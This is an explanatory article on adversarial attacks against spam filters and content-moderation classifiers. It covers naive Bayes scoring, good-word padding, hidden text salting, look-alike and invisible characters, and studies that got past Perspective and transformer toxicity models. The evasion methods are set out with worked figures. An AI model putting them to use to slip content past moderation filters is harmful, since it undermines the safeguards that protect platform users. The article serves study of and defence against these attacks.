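# Adversarial attacks on spam filters and content-moderation classifiers, and the stakes of filtering hateful content automatically

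## How a learned filter decides what to block

Spam filters and content-moderation classifiers sort messages into allowed and disallowed. A spam filter keeps unwanted bulk email out of an inbox. A content-moderation classifier screens social media posts for material that the platform's rules or the law forbid, including hateful content, which attacks people for traits such as race, religion or sexuality. Most of these programs now learn from examples. People label many messages as acceptable or not, and the software finds the features that separate the two groups.

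An adversarial attack on a learned filter is a deliberate attempt to make it err. The attacker usually rewrites a message so that it gets through, but sometimes corrupts the examples the filter learns from. Academic study of the problem goes back to 2004. Research from that year and soon after showed that a few well-chosen changes could get a spam email past a simple learned filter while keeping the email readable, according to *Wild Patterns*, a 2018 survey of the field by Biggio and Roli.

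Letting a threat through, or mistakenly taking down a lawful post, can do much more harm than letting through a spam email, which wastes a second or two of its reader's time. Spam filters and content-moderation classifiers work in much the same way, though, and the method is easier to follow in email.

### From text to a score

Most filters of the 1990s ran on hand-written rules, such as blocking any email whose body contained the phrase "be over 21". In *A Plan for Spam*, an essay that did much to popularise learned filters, the programmer Paul Graham (2002) recalled spending about six months on such rules. Looking for the single word "click" caught 79.7% of Graham's spam, with only 1.2% false positives. The last few percent of spam was much harder to catch, and making the rules stricter blocked more innocent email.

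A learned filter replaces the rules with counts. Suppose an email reads, in full, "Winner! Claim today." The filter first cuts the text into tokens, which are mostly words, though a price or part of a web address can also be a token. Graham's first filter ignored capitals and exclamation marks, so every form of "free" had the same spam probability, about 0.76. *Better Bayesian Filtering* (Graham, 2003) describes a later version, in which tokens kept their capitals and punctuation and were marked with the part of the email they came from. In that version, "free" scored 0.65 in the body and 0.98 in the subject line, while "free!!" scored 0.9999. Because it treated capitals differently, the new filter also blocked an innocent email that somebody in Egypt had written all in capitals. Graham says the older filter would have let it through.

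The filter uses the tokens to build features, the properties it treats as evidence. The simplest features record whether a message contains a particular word, such as "winner". In *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (1998), one of the first two papers on the method, Sahami, Dumais and colleagues added about 35 telltale phrases and some 20 features unrelated to wording. These included the type of domain the sender used, whether the message had an attachment, the hour it arrived (most junk came at night) and the proportion of symbols in the subject line.

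Word-presence features discard word order. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) illustrates this with a sales pitch, "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!", and a piece of consumer advice, "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The two messages differ in meaning but contain the same words, so a filter that checks only which words are present cannot tell them apart.

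The filter then turns the features into a score. The classic method is naive Bayes, which *Spam Filtering with Naive Bayes* describes as very popular in both commercial and open-source filters. It starts from the odds that any message at all is spam (the prior odds) and multiplies them by one ratio for each word:

odds of spam = prior odds × (share of spam containing word 1 ÷ share of legitimate mail containing word 1) × (the same ratio for word 2) × …

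The figures in this example are invented, but they show how the calculation works for the email above. "Winner" occurs in 4% of spam and 0.1% of legitimate mail, a ratio of 40. "Claim" occurs in 5% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail, a ratio of 5. "Today" is equally common in both, so its ratio is 1 and it doesn't affect the result. If spam and legitimate mail are equally likely, the prior odds are 1 to 1, and the odds that this email is spam are 40 × 5 = 200 to 1, a probability of 200/201, or about 0.995.

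That number depends on two assumptions. The first, which makes the method "naive", is that each word is independent evidence. If "winner" and "claim" nearly always appeared together, in spam and legitimate mail alike, then "claim" would add almost nothing once "winner" had been counted, and the true odds would be nearer 40 to 1. Naive Bayes therefore tends to give overconfident scores. Sahami and colleagues did not believe that their probabilities were very accurate, but the ranking of messages was good enough to filter by. The second assumption is the even prior, which Graham chose because the proportion of spam in incoming mail swung from hour to hour. If only one message in a hundred were spam, the same two words would give odds of about 2 to 1.

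A word that is more common in legitimate mail than in spam has a ratio below 1, so multiplying by it lowers the score. This is why padding a spam message with innocent text can work. One of the rare spams to get past Graham's first filter did so by luck, because it was full of programming terms, such as "perl" and "python", that were common in his own correspondence.

### The threshold and the two errors

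The operator sets a threshold, and the filter acts on messages that score above it. With a threshold of 0.9, the "winner" email, which scored 0.995, goes to the spam folder. A platform can also leave a post up but demote it so that fewer people see it, or send it to a person to judge. Some filters have a middle band for doubtful cases. SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter, labels these messages "unsure". *Algorithmic content moderation*, a 2020 overview of the technology by Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach, classes blocking and removal as "hard" consequences, and flagging and demotion as "soft" ones.

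Every threshold produces both false positives, which are acceptable messages that the filter blocks, and false negatives, which are disallowed messages that it lets through. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues (2000), in *An Experimental Comparison of Naive Bayesian and Keyword-Based Anti-Spam Filtering*, worked out what a threshold implies about how bad each error is relative to the other. If wrongly blocking a legitimate email is λ times as bad as letting one spam through, blocking makes sense only when the odds of spam exceed λ to 1, or a probability of λ/(1 + λ). A threshold of 0.9 therefore implies that losing one legitimate email is as bad as letting nine spams through, and the 0.999 threshold that Sahami and colleagues used implies that it is as bad as letting 999 through. Our "winner" email, with spam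 odds of 200 to 1, would be blocked at a threshold of 0.9 but not at 0.999.

A filter's overall performance can be measured by its precision, the share of blocked messages that were spam, and its recall, the share of all spam that it blocked. Androutsopoulos and colleagues tested the hand-written keyword patterns in Microsoft Outlook 2000 on 481 spam and 618 legitimate emails. The patterns caught 255 of the spam emails, a recall of 53%, and wrongly blocked 13 legitimate ones, for a precision of 95%. Naive Bayes, in its best configuration at a threshold of 0.9, reached 76% recall and 98.5% precision on the same emails.

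At 0.999, precision rose to nearly 99%, yet by the researchers' own measure the user would have done better with no filter at all. The measure treated one lost email as being as bad as 999 spams, so a single false positive outweighed the trouble of deleting all 481 spams by hand. The researchers concluded that a filter of this quality was fit for use only with some safety net, such as returning a blocked message to its sender with a request to send it again to a private address.

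Graham also considered false positives much worse than missed spam, partly because people check the blocked mail less often as a filter improves. Graham's own results were far better than those in the academic tests. In one month, four of about 1,750 spams got through, and up to that point the filter had wrongly blocked five of about 7,740 legitimate emails. These figures come from one person's mail, filtered by software trained on that person's mail, and Graham did not trust the false-positive rate.

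A filter can also perform better on a test collection than on a user's actual mail. Using all their extra features, Sahami and colleagues reported 98.3% recall and 100% precision on 251 test messages, most of them spam. When they tried the method on all the mail one user had received over a year, about a fifth of it spam, recall fell to 80% and precision to 92.3%.

### Lists, learners and fingerprints

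Social media platforms still use word lists, which are cheap and let anyone see why a post was caught. But Gorwa and colleagues point out that users work out what is on the list and change their spelling to avoid it, while the list blocks harmless uses of the same words, and even innocent words that contain a rude one. Early attempts to detect hostile messages went a little further and looked for commands ("get lost!") and for pronouns followed by an insult ("you jerk").

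A Bayesian filter weighs every word it has counted, so no single word has to decide the result. It also adapts when spammers start to misspell a word, because the misspelling soon appears in the spam examples. The misspelling then becomes stronger evidence of spam than the correct spelling, since it almost never appears in legitimate email.

Neural classifiers also learn from labelled examples, but they convert the text into long lists of numbers and pass these through many layers of adjustable weights. This lets word order and context affect the score, but it makes the reasons for any one decision much harder to find than in a table of word ratios. With a language-model moderator, the operator gives a large language model a written policy and asks it whether a message breaks that policy. In principle, the operator can change the rules by editing the policy, without collecting new examples.

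A filter can block copies of known files without judging their content. It computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, for each file that people have already identified as forbidden, and compares the hash of every new upload with these fingerprints. An ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely if one pixel changes, so moderation systems tend to use perceptual hashes, which capture features such as shapes and stay similar when somebody crops or recolours the picture. After a gunman live-streamed the murder of worshippers at a mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, users tried to upload the video to Facebook at least 1.5 million times in 24 hours. Facebook stopped about 1.2 million of those copies before they appeared, and added fingerprints of about 800 variants to a database that it shares with other companies. Matching works well for copies, but a new video of a different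 attack has no fingerprint on file, so only a person or a classifier can catch it.

Large services run several of these methods together. *The War Against Spam*, an early account of Google's email defences by its engineers Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, describes hand-written rules, learned rules, clustering and a reputation score for each sender. The score was based on the spam and legitimate mail previously sent from an internet address or domain, and mail from senders with very low scores went straight to spam regardless of its content. Spammers responded by opening thousands of accounts at reputable free email services, and they got past the puzzles meant to block automated sign-ups by outsourcing them to people.

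The engineers' most awkward problem was the source of their labels. Gmail's filter learned largely from users who pressed "Report Spam" or "Not Spam". Many users never pressed either, and those who did corrected only mistakes, so the system had to infer the remaining labels. If fewer than half the recipients of a new kind of spam reported it, the unreported copies could enter the training data as good mail and outnumber the reported ones, and the filter would learn to treat that spam as good mail. A phishing campaign, in which the sender poses as a bank or similar organization to steal passwords, could change its content by the hour, which left little time to collect better labels.

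Filters still use much the same signals. *Understanding Gmail's spam filters* (Kumaran), a later explanation from Google, lists the main ones as the sender's internet address and domain, whether bulk senders are authenticated, and user feedback. The text models have changed more. Google (2023) added a neural text encoder built to tolerate typing errors, and *Email scams surge over the holiday* (Wen, 2024) reported that a large language model trained on spam, phishing and malicious software was blocking 20% more spam than before. Google says Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, but that figure covers all the layers together and gives little idea of how well the text classifier would do alone.

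### Why "hateful" is harder to label than "spam"

Androutsopoulos and colleagues observed that a message is spam because it is sent blindly to thousands of people, so any otherwise legitimate email becomes spam if someone sends it that way. Text filters work only because spammers happen to write about a narrow range of things in a recognisable style. Bulk sending also leaves traces outside the text, in sending volumes and sender records. This helps the defender because rewording the message does not erase those traces.

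The label is also fairly easy to get. Taylor and colleagues define spam as anything the user does not want, so the owner of an inbox can label a message with a click. Some people want the bulk mail that others report, and political fundraising emails are a recurring source of dispute. Horne (2026), in *Gmail is making it a little harder for you to ignore political fundraising emails*, reported that in August 2026 Google announced a scheme under which verified US political committees can avoid Gmail's usual spam filtering if their spam rate stays below 0.3%. But a provider can correctly treat the same newsletter as spam for one user and not for another.

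A moderation decision on a public post applies to everyone, and no single reader has the authority to make it. Definitions of hateful content differ between platforms, countries' laws and research datasets. One definition may protect a group that another leaves out, or count as hateful an insult that another labels only "offensive". Gorwa and colleagues note that human reviewers label training texts according to a particular working definition of offence, abuse or hate speech. A classifier trained under one definition will therefore appear to make errors when judged by another.

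Even under a fixed definition, whether a post is hateful can depend on its context. A slur can be an attack, a quotation in a complaint about an attack, or a word that members of the group use among themselves. The text alone often does not show which, so a labeller who sees a post without the surrounding conversation has to guess. Labellers also differ in what they find threatening and in how well they know the dialect or the joke, so two careful people can label the same post differently under the same rules. Developers commonly treat the majority label as correct. The accuracy of a hate classifier therefore measures how often it agrees with a particular group of people applying a particular definition, and some of its false positives and false negatives will be posts on which the labellers themselves disagreed.

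### Kinds of attack, and what the attacker knows

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, proposed the classification of attacks on which most later work builds. It asks whether the attacker influences the training data, whether the aim is to get forbidden material through or to disrupt normal use, and whether the attack concerns one particular message or any message of a broad class. Biggio and Roli use the names that have since become standard. An evasion attack changes a message so that an already trained filter lets it through, and a poisoning attack corrupts the examples or user reports from which the filter learns. The 2010 paper by Barreno and colleagues supplies a spam example for each combination:

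| | Aim: get disallowed messages through | Aim: disrupt normal use |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker leaves the training data alone | Disguise a spam message until it passes (evasion) | Flood somebody's inbox |
| Attacker influences the training data (poisoning) | Send harmless mail that resembles a coming spam campaign, so that the filter learns to accept it | Send spam full of ordinary words, so that the filter learns to block ordinary mail |

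Attacks that cause false positives get less attention than evasion, but they have obvious uses. Barreno and colleagues imagine a merchant who wants a filter to block a competitor's customers. Similarly, a group on a social media platform might want its opponents' lawful posts taken down.

In evasion, unlike poisoning, the altered message must still serve its purpose. Spam can't sell anything if nobody can read it, and careful studies count an attack as successful only if people still understand the text. Biggio and Roli trace one series of evasions and defenses that began in 2005, when spammers moved their text into attached images, where text filters could not read it. Defenders responded by fingerprinting known spam images and using software to extract text from pictures. Spammers then added random visual noise, much like that in the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, and defenders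 turned to classifiers trained on the look of the image itself.

How hard it is to attack a filter depends on what the attacker knows. At one extreme, the attacker knows the training data, the features, the algorithm and the weights. Researchers study this case because it puts an upper limit on the damage, and it is realistic when a filter is open-source and runs the same way everywhere. More often, the attacker can only send test messages, or queries, and observe the response. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes attacks where the response gives only a label from those where it includes the model's confidence. The difference is large in practice, because an attacker who sees the confidence score can tell that swapping one word lowered it from 0.97 to 0.93, and keep going. If the attacker sees only that both versions were blocked, they can't tell that the swap helped.

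Biggio and Roli point out that even an attacker who can only query a filter knows something about it, although they label this case "zero knowledge". The attacker knows that the filter is meant to catch spam, and so has a fair idea of what it learned from and which changes to a message might affect it. That is enough to train a substitute filter on similar mail, refine a message against the substitute, and then try it on the real filter. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues advised defenders to assume that the learning algorithm is public knowledge, and warned that an attacker who knows it may need only a few well-chosen queries.

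Operators can still limit the feedback spammers get. Taylor and colleagues considered sorting each user's spam folder by score, which would have helped people find wrongly blocked mail near the bottom. They saw that it would also help spammers, who regularly send test messages to see whether they arrive. The order of the folder would have shown spammers how close each message came to being delivered.

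## Padding a message with innocent words

The email "Winner! Claim today." had odds of 200 to 1 of being spam, so a filter with a threshold of 0.9 blocked it. Suppose the spammer adds words that are four times as common in legitimate mail as in spam, as "agenda" and "attached" might be in an office. Each word multiplies the odds by 1/4, so two of them cut the odds to 200 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 12.5 to 1. That is a probability of 0.93, and the filter still blocks the email. A third word cuts the odds to about 3 to 1, a probability of 0.76, so the filter delivers the email with its sales pitch unchanged.

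Researchers call padding a message with innocent words a good-word attack. Most earlier research on attacking spam filters concentrated on it, according to *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025).

The attack works because the filter adds up its evidence one word at a time. Multiplying ratios is the same as adding their logarithms, and Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, write the score of a naive Bayes filter in this form:

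score = log(prior odds) + log(ratio for word 1) + log(ratio for word 2) + …

Each word has a fixed weight, which is positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. In base-2 logarithms, "winner" and "claim" together add 7.6, each innocent word subtracts 2, and the 0.9 threshold is at 3.2. The sum doesn't depend on whether the words are related, so "agenda" lowers the score as much at the end of a sales pitch as in a note from a colleague. The total also has no lower limit, so enough innocent words will outweigh any evidence of spam. If the operator lowered the threshold to 0.5, the spammer would need only one more innocent word, and the filter would block more legitimate mail.

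### Which words to add

A spammer usually can't see the filter's weights and has to guess which words will help. Wittel and Wu (2004), in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, compared two ways of guessing. They took one very short spam, an advertisement for anti-spyware software, and added between 10 and 400 words to it, making 1,000 versions at each length. Some versions used random dictionary words, and others used random words from a list of common English words, from which the researchers had removed those typical of spam.

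SpamBayes, one of the two filters Wittel and Wu tested, handled 100 added dictionary words fairly well, labelling 978 of the 1,000 messages "unsure" and accepting none as legitimate. With 100 common words, it accepted 943, and it still accepted 735 after the original advertisement was added to its training data. The other filter, CRM114, caught every message, and the common words mostly raised its spam score. Wittel and Wu suggest that the added words may have formed sequences that CRM114 already associated with spam. The experiment is good evidence that some filters resisted padding, but it doesn't show which feature of CRM114 was responsible, because the researchers trained the two filters differently and every test message was a version of the same advertisement.

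Lowd and Meek ran a much larger test. They trained two filters on 500,000 emails that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate. One was naive Bayes. The other was a maximum entropy filter, which also adds up word weights but sets them all together, so as to separate the two classes as well as possible, and does not assume that words are independent. Lowd and Meek then calculated how many added words would get half of the currently blocked spam through:

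| How the attacker chose the words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | No number was enough | No number was enough |
| Commonest words in ordinary English | 898 to 1,920 | 845 to 2,110 |
| Words much commoner in ordinary English than in spam | 112 to 257 | 149 to 735 |
| First good words found with test queries | 59 (3,083 queries) | 20 (4,262 queries) |
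| Best words found with test queries | 29 (61,982 queries) | 9 (68,987 queries) |

The ranges come from four collections of English that the researchers used to build the lists, including news articles and internet discussion posts. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because spammers had been adding random words for some time and an unusual word had become more likely to appear in spam than in legitimate mail. The third method needed only public text and a public archive of spam, without access to the filter or anyone's private mail.

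An attacker who can send test messages through the filter needs to add far fewer words. The attacker first finds a message so close to the threshold that one word can change its classification, then tests other words on that message. Lowd and Meek thought that sending 100,000 test emails would be reasonable to get 10 million spams past a filter, though even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

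On ordinary mail, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes when both were set to the same false-positive rate. But an attacker with test queries could beat it with about a third as many words. Its most innocent word supplied 63% of the weight needed to get a typical blocked spam through, compared with 13% for the most innocent word in naive Bayes. Training the maximum entropy filter to avoid such large weights made the attacker need 60% to 100% more words, but it was still easier to beat than naive Bayes. So a filter's accuracy on ordinary mail is a poor guide to how well it resists padding, and dropping naive Bayes's independence assumption does not remove the vulnerability.

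Both filters in this test wrongly blocked 10% of legitimate mail, a rate no email provider would accept, although some of those "errors" were probably users' labelling mistakes. The filters were more vulnerable when Lowd and Meek tried a rate of 5%. A word filter with a realistic false-positive rate would presumably be more vulnerable still if it were used without other layers of filtering.

The only remedy the researchers found was frequent retraining. In a small experiment, they added up to 100 words to each spam message, stopping as soon as it got through. Naive Bayes blocked 63% or 87% less spam than before, depending on the word list, and maximum entropy blocked over 99% less. After being retrained on a separate set of padded spam, both filters blocked about as much as they had before the attack. However, training on padded spam may lead a filter to count the innocent words against ordinary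 mail.

POPFile, a Bayesian filter, was easier to fool with padding because it counted a word again every time it was repeated. *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (Guillion and Graham-Cumming, 2006) showed that repeating a single ordinary word could be enough to get spam through. In one author's mail, the word "one" was slightly more common in legitimate messages than in spam, with a ratio of about 0.867. Repeating it 1,000 times multiplied the odds of spam by 0.867 to the power of 1,000, or roughly 10⁻⁶², and a drug advertisement that POPFile had scored at 0.9998 went through.

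For long-time POPFile users, between 50% and 80% of the 100 most common English words that the filter didn't already ignore were associated more with legitimate mail than with spam. From these word counts, the authors estimated that a randomly chosen common word would succeed that often, but they did not test this by sending spam. Repeating a word would not have helped against SpamBayes, which counted each word once per message. Capping repeats would have protected POPFile in the same way.

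### Scoring an email in pieces

Spammers can pad messages with real text as well as lists of words. *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks* (Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge, 2008) describes an experiment by Webb and colleagues on about a million emails. Four filters were up to 98% accurate on normal mail, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 75% when Webb and colleagues combined spam with portions of legitimate messages. Retraining helped there too. However, Jorgensen and colleagues point out that retraining works only if the next padded messages contain the same innocent words the filter has learned from.

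They proposed changing how the filter combines its evidence. Their filter divides an email into pieces and treats the whole email as spam if any one piece is spam:

probability that the email is legitimate = (probability that piece 1 is legitimate) × (probability that piece 2 is legitimate) × …

Suppose one piece contains "Winner! Claim today." and has a 1 in 201 chance of being legitimate. The other pieces can only multiply that chance by a number no greater than 1, so adding innocent text can't raise it.

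The difficulty is separating the pitch from the padding. The simplest method is to cut the email in half, which fails if the padding is long enough to dominate both halves or if the spammer scatters it through the pitch. The most successful method sorted the words, regardless of position, into those more common in spam, those more common in legitimate mail and those about equally common in both.

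Jorgensen and colleagues tested these filters on 36,674 emails in date order, training on one batch and testing on the next. They added innocent words to half of the spam, and set each filter so that 90% of the messages it blocked were spam. The table gives each filter's recall:

| Filter | No padding | 500 words added to half of the spam |
|---|---|---|
| Words sorted into three groups | 96.3% | 92.7% |
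| Email cut in half | 97.2% | 67.3% |
| Logistic regression (a form of maximum entropy) | 98.6% | 56.7% |
| Support vector machine (another common classifier) | 98.4% | 53.1% |
| Naive Bayes | 98.4% | 50.0% |

Half of the spam had no padding, so naive Bayes did about as well as a filter that caught all the unpadded spam and missed all the padded spam. The three-group filter's performance dropped very little. It did slightly worse than the ordinary filters on unpadded mail, which seems a small drawback.

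The researchers also tried keeping only the group of words that leaned towards spam. Padding then had no effect, but recall never rose above 75.7%. Innocent words are real evidence that a message is legitimate, and a filter that ignores them loses that evidence on every email, including the great majority that nobody has tampered with.

Their defence was weaker against an attacker who knew the training data and the selected features, and added every useful word to every spam. Under that attack, the three ordinary classifiers each caught less than 6% of the spam. The three-group filter still caught 74%, but nearly a quarter of what it blocked was legitimate mail. The researchers considered all the filters effectively defeated, but noted that no real spammer would know so much.

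### The same weakness in hate-speech classifiers

Good-word attacks were well known in spam filtering for more than a decade before anyone tried them systematically on hate speech. In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) rebuilt seven classifiers from four earlier papers. Two were trained on about 116,000 Wikipedia comments, some of which were personal attacks, and used short sequences of characters as features. The other five, four of them neural networks, were trained on Twitter posts and used whole words. Of the Twitter datasets, one had labels for racist and sexist posts, one covered hatred of refugees and Muslims, and one separated hate speech from merely offensive language.

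The researchers added between 10 and 50 random common words to each hateful text. They measured the result with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. One neural network fell from 0.70 to 0.27, and to 0.15 when the added words came from the non-hateful posts in its own training data. Another fell from 0.69 to 0.18. The two character-based classifiers fell from 0.75 to about 0.5, so they were no safer from padding than some of the others. Only one classifier's score barely changed, that of a simple word-based model trained to distinguish hateful, offensive and ordinary posts. Most of its training examples were offensive, and everyday words are not evidence that a post is offensive.

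In a second attack, the researchers removed all the spaces from a hateful text and added the word "love". A word-based classifier looks up each word in the vocabulary it learned in training, which doesn't include a whole sentence run together. It therefore registers one unknown word, which provides almost no evidence about the text, followed by "love", which is strong evidence of a harmless post. The attack reduced the F1 scores of all five word-based classifiers to 0.01 or less. The character-based classifiers could still find fragments of the original words, and their scores fell only from 0.75 to 0.52 and 0.55.

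The attack also worked on Perspective, Google's tool for scoring how "toxic" a comment is. Nine insulting comments, mostly about politics, scored between 0.88 and 0.99 before the change and between 0.15 and 0.37 after it. Perspective described anything under 0.40 as unlikely to be toxic. The test was very small, and no readers checked the altered texts. Gröndahl and colleagues judged for themselves that people could recover the meaning of a sentence without spaces, which is plausible for a short insult but less so for a long post.

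Adding padded examples to the training data repaired most of the damage from the longer word lists. The network that had dropped to 0.27 recovered to 0.68. The added examples did not help the word-based classifiers against removed spaces, because each run-together sentence is a new unknown word.

Gröndahl and colleagues argue that the problem is treating hate-speech detection as ordinary classification. A classifier labels a text by the class it resembles more overall, but one hateful sentence makes a post hateful, and surrounding it with pleasant sentences usually doesn't change that. The researchers suggest looking only for signs of hate, perhaps by going back to keywords.

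This seems right about padding, but the proposed fix has a drawback, because surrounding text sometimes changes what a post means, as with a quoted slur. In the researchers' own tests, adding a swear word to "I love you" raised Perspective's rating from 0.02 to 0.77, which shows what can happen when a single word dominates the score. Jorgensen and colleagues had found a similar trade-off in email when they discarded the innocent words and lost a fifth of their recall.

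These classifiers are now old, but newer ones have the same weakness. In *No offence, Bert*, Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2023) tried the attack on transformers, the type of neural network that also underlies large language models. They added positive words to the phrase "I hate you", or to a slightly ruder version if a model didn't score the first as toxic. Nine words were enough to bring the toxicity score below 0.5 for almost every publicly available model they tested. For one widely used type of model, the score fell from 0.95 to 0.30. A single positive sentence could work better than a list of words, and lowered one classifier's score from 0.96 to 0.001.

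Padding did not always work. One model still rated the phrase as toxic after 252 added words, and Perspective's score fell only from 0.90 to 0.85 after 16. Retraining one model on padded examples restored its accuracy, but a version trained on messages padded with lists of words caught only 68% of toxic messages padded with sentences.

Perspective did not resist every kind of padding. In *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026), texts that mixed toxic material with benign words got past it about 95% of the time or more. The benign words were inserted into the toxic text, whereas Berezin and colleagues had put theirs at one end. The paper also plots the texts as embeddings, lists of numbers that place similar texts near each other. With 10% of the benign words kept, the mixed texts overlapped with toxic ones, and with 90% kept, they lay among the benign ones.

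### Hidden padding in real email

A thousand stray words at the end of an advertisement look odd to the recipient, so a spammer has a reason to hide the padding. This is possible because emails are usually written in HTML, the language of web pages, which lets the sender include text that the mail program does not display. Adding more hidden padding has little drawback, so even the inefficient lists in Lowd and Meek's experiment become practical.

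Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, an account of Google's experience with abuse, describes an early case in which a spammer noticed that when an email contained the same multipart attachment several times, Gmail displayed only the last one. The spammer put an invisible part first and filled it with the names of many reputable web domains. This padding targeted the evidence a filter gets from links and domains. Bursztein does not say how many messages were involved or how many reached an inbox.

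Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, has done the most sustained public monitoring of hidden text in malicious email, tracking it from March 2024 to July 2025. It calls the practice "hidden text salting". In January 2025, it reported in *Seasoning email threats with hidden text salting* that the practice had become more common in the second half of 2024.

The hidden text was most often in the body of the email, but it also appeared in attachments, headers and the preview line that an inbox shows after the subject. A scam email posing as PayPal contained an invisible sentence confirming an order, and a phishing email posing as a health insurer contained a hidden line about soup recipes. In other messages, senders broke up brand names with invisible characters, which is a form of disguise rather than padding.

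Another email, which posed as a message from the American tool retailer Harbor Freight, was in English but contained hidden French words. Microsoft's filter recorded its language as French. This mistake could help a spammer if later stages of the filter depend on the language, but Talos does not report whether it got the email delivered.

Talos also tried to measure how common hidden content is. Between 30 July and 1 September 2025, its researchers checked emails reclassified by Cisco's customers for nine formatting instructions that can make content invisible. They found these far more often in spam and other threats than in legitimate mail. The comparison is rough because the emails that customers reclassify are not a random sample, and the same instructions have legitimate uses, such as hiding tracking images or adapting a newsletter to a phone screen. Talos found those uses in legitimate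 mail, so a filter that blocked every email with hidden content would produce false positives.

Talos did not measure how often hidden padding works. That would require sending the same messages through the same filter with and without the hidden text and comparing how many arrived. Talos asserts that inserting random characters between keywords greatly increases a campaign's success rate, but gives no figure. Elsewhere in the report, it calls the effect of hidden text on email defences "underexplored". It did use individual examples to show that small amounts of hidden text could change how a language model interpreted an email.

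Later reports have the same gap. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) counts more than a million phishing emails between April and July 2026 that promised rewards or gift cards and contained hidden stories or project notes, with words such as "puppy" and "book". The count includes only emails that Barracuda detected, so it shows how popular the method is with attackers but not how many other messages got through. Barracuda, which sells email security, says that text generators now let attackers write different padding for every message at almost no cost. Lowd and Meek suggested in 2005 that a language model could turn a list of good words into sentences.

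Figures on the outcome of such attacks are rare, but Microsoft (2026) published one for a related campaign that put invisible characters inside words such as "funding" and sent more than two million messages a day at its peak. Other layers of Microsoft's filter, including sender reputation and link checks, flagged over 99% of the messages without having to detect the hidden characters.

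## Disguising words so that people can read them and filters cannot

A spammer can disguise the telltale words in a message, instead of outweighing them with padding, so that a reader still recognises them but the filter doesn't. In the invented email "Winner! Claim today.", "winner" multiplied the odds of spam by 40 and "claim" by 5. If the spammer writes "winner" in a form that is new to the filter, the filter has no ratio for it and in effect uses 1. The odds drop from 200:1 to 5:1, a probability of 0.83, and the email gets past a threshold of 0.9.

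Disguising words removes evidence of spam but, unlike padding, adds no evidence that the message is legitimate. Even a spammer who disguised every word could therefore only bring the score back to the prior odds. That is usually enough to get the message through, because a filter that blocked mail at the prior odds would block every message it knew nothing about.

### What the software receives

People read the shapes on a screen, but software receives a number for each character. Unicode, the standard that assigns these numbers, covers nearly all the world's scripts. Characters with different numbers can look the same, as the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "a" do in most fonts. Some characters are invisible, such as those that control whether two neighbouring letters join up.

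The table shows how three kinds of disguise change a harmless word. The tokens are only examples, since filters split text differently.

| Disguise | What a person sees | What the software receives | Possible tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | garden | garden | garden |
| Misspelling | gadren | gadren | gad, ren |
| Look-alike letter | garden | g, Cyrillic a, rden | g, unknown, rden |
| Invisible character | garden | gar, invisible character, den | gar, unknown, den |

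A filter that looks up whole words finds no entry for any of the disguised versions. Most neural classifiers split unfamiliar words into shorter pieces, which helps with some misspellings. But *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), a study of attacks on fact-checking software, explains that characters outside the model's vocabulary turn into a generic "unknown" token or lead to the wrong pieces. The pieces may also have unrelated associations ("den" has little to do with gardens), so the effect on a neural classifier is harder to predict than on naive Bayes.

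Readers barely notice some of these changes. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) found that replacing characters with similar-looking ones sharply reduced the performance of neural models on several language tasks, but affected people only mildly or not at all. The attacker doesn't need to know the language. Defenders can use existing lists of characters that share a shape or that people commonly confuse. The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard, publishes these lists, according to *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024).

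Coded vocabulary is a separate problem, because the filter can read a code word perfectly well and still not know what it means.

### Misspelled insults and the end of Perspective

In February 2017, Google and its sister unit Jigsaw launched Perspective, a tool that scores how "toxic" a comment is. They trained it on comments that panels of ten people had rated on a scale from "very toxic" to "very healthy". A demonstration website let anyone type in a phrase and see its score.

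On 24 February 2017, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues tested misspelled versions of nine sample insults from Perspective's own website, as they report in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*. The original phrases scored between 79% and 91% for toxicity. When the researchers doubled or swapped letters, or separated them with dots or spaces, the scores fell to between 2% and 20%. Adding one letter to "idiot" lowered the score of a comment about climate change from 84% to 20%. A misspelling that worked in one phrase usually worked in others, so an attacker could build a dictionary of them.

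The researchers also found that Perspective gave most random and misspelled words the same score, 34%, which suggests that this was its default for words it didn't recognise. Adding "not" to the sample insults barely lowered their scores. "It's not stupid and wrong" still scored 83%, compared with 89% for the original. Perspective seems to have depended heavily on whether an insulting word was present, which would explain both the misses and the false alarms.

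This test covered only nine phrases on one day, and the researchers did not ask readers about the altered versions, although a doubled letter is easy to read. Larger tests soon had similar results. In *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2019) disguised toxic words or surrounded them with harmless ones, and in some cases cut the recall of the best neural detectors by more than half.

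News organizations did adopt Perspective, including The New York Times and Spain's El País, and *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) says it improved greatly in its first three years in response to criticism. It also seems to have got better at handling misspellings. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026) reports tests in which standard programs for altering letters got about a third of harmful phrases past it. But Perspective also missed between 6% and 38% of unaltered phrases, depending on the type of harm, so the alterations may account for only a small part of that third.

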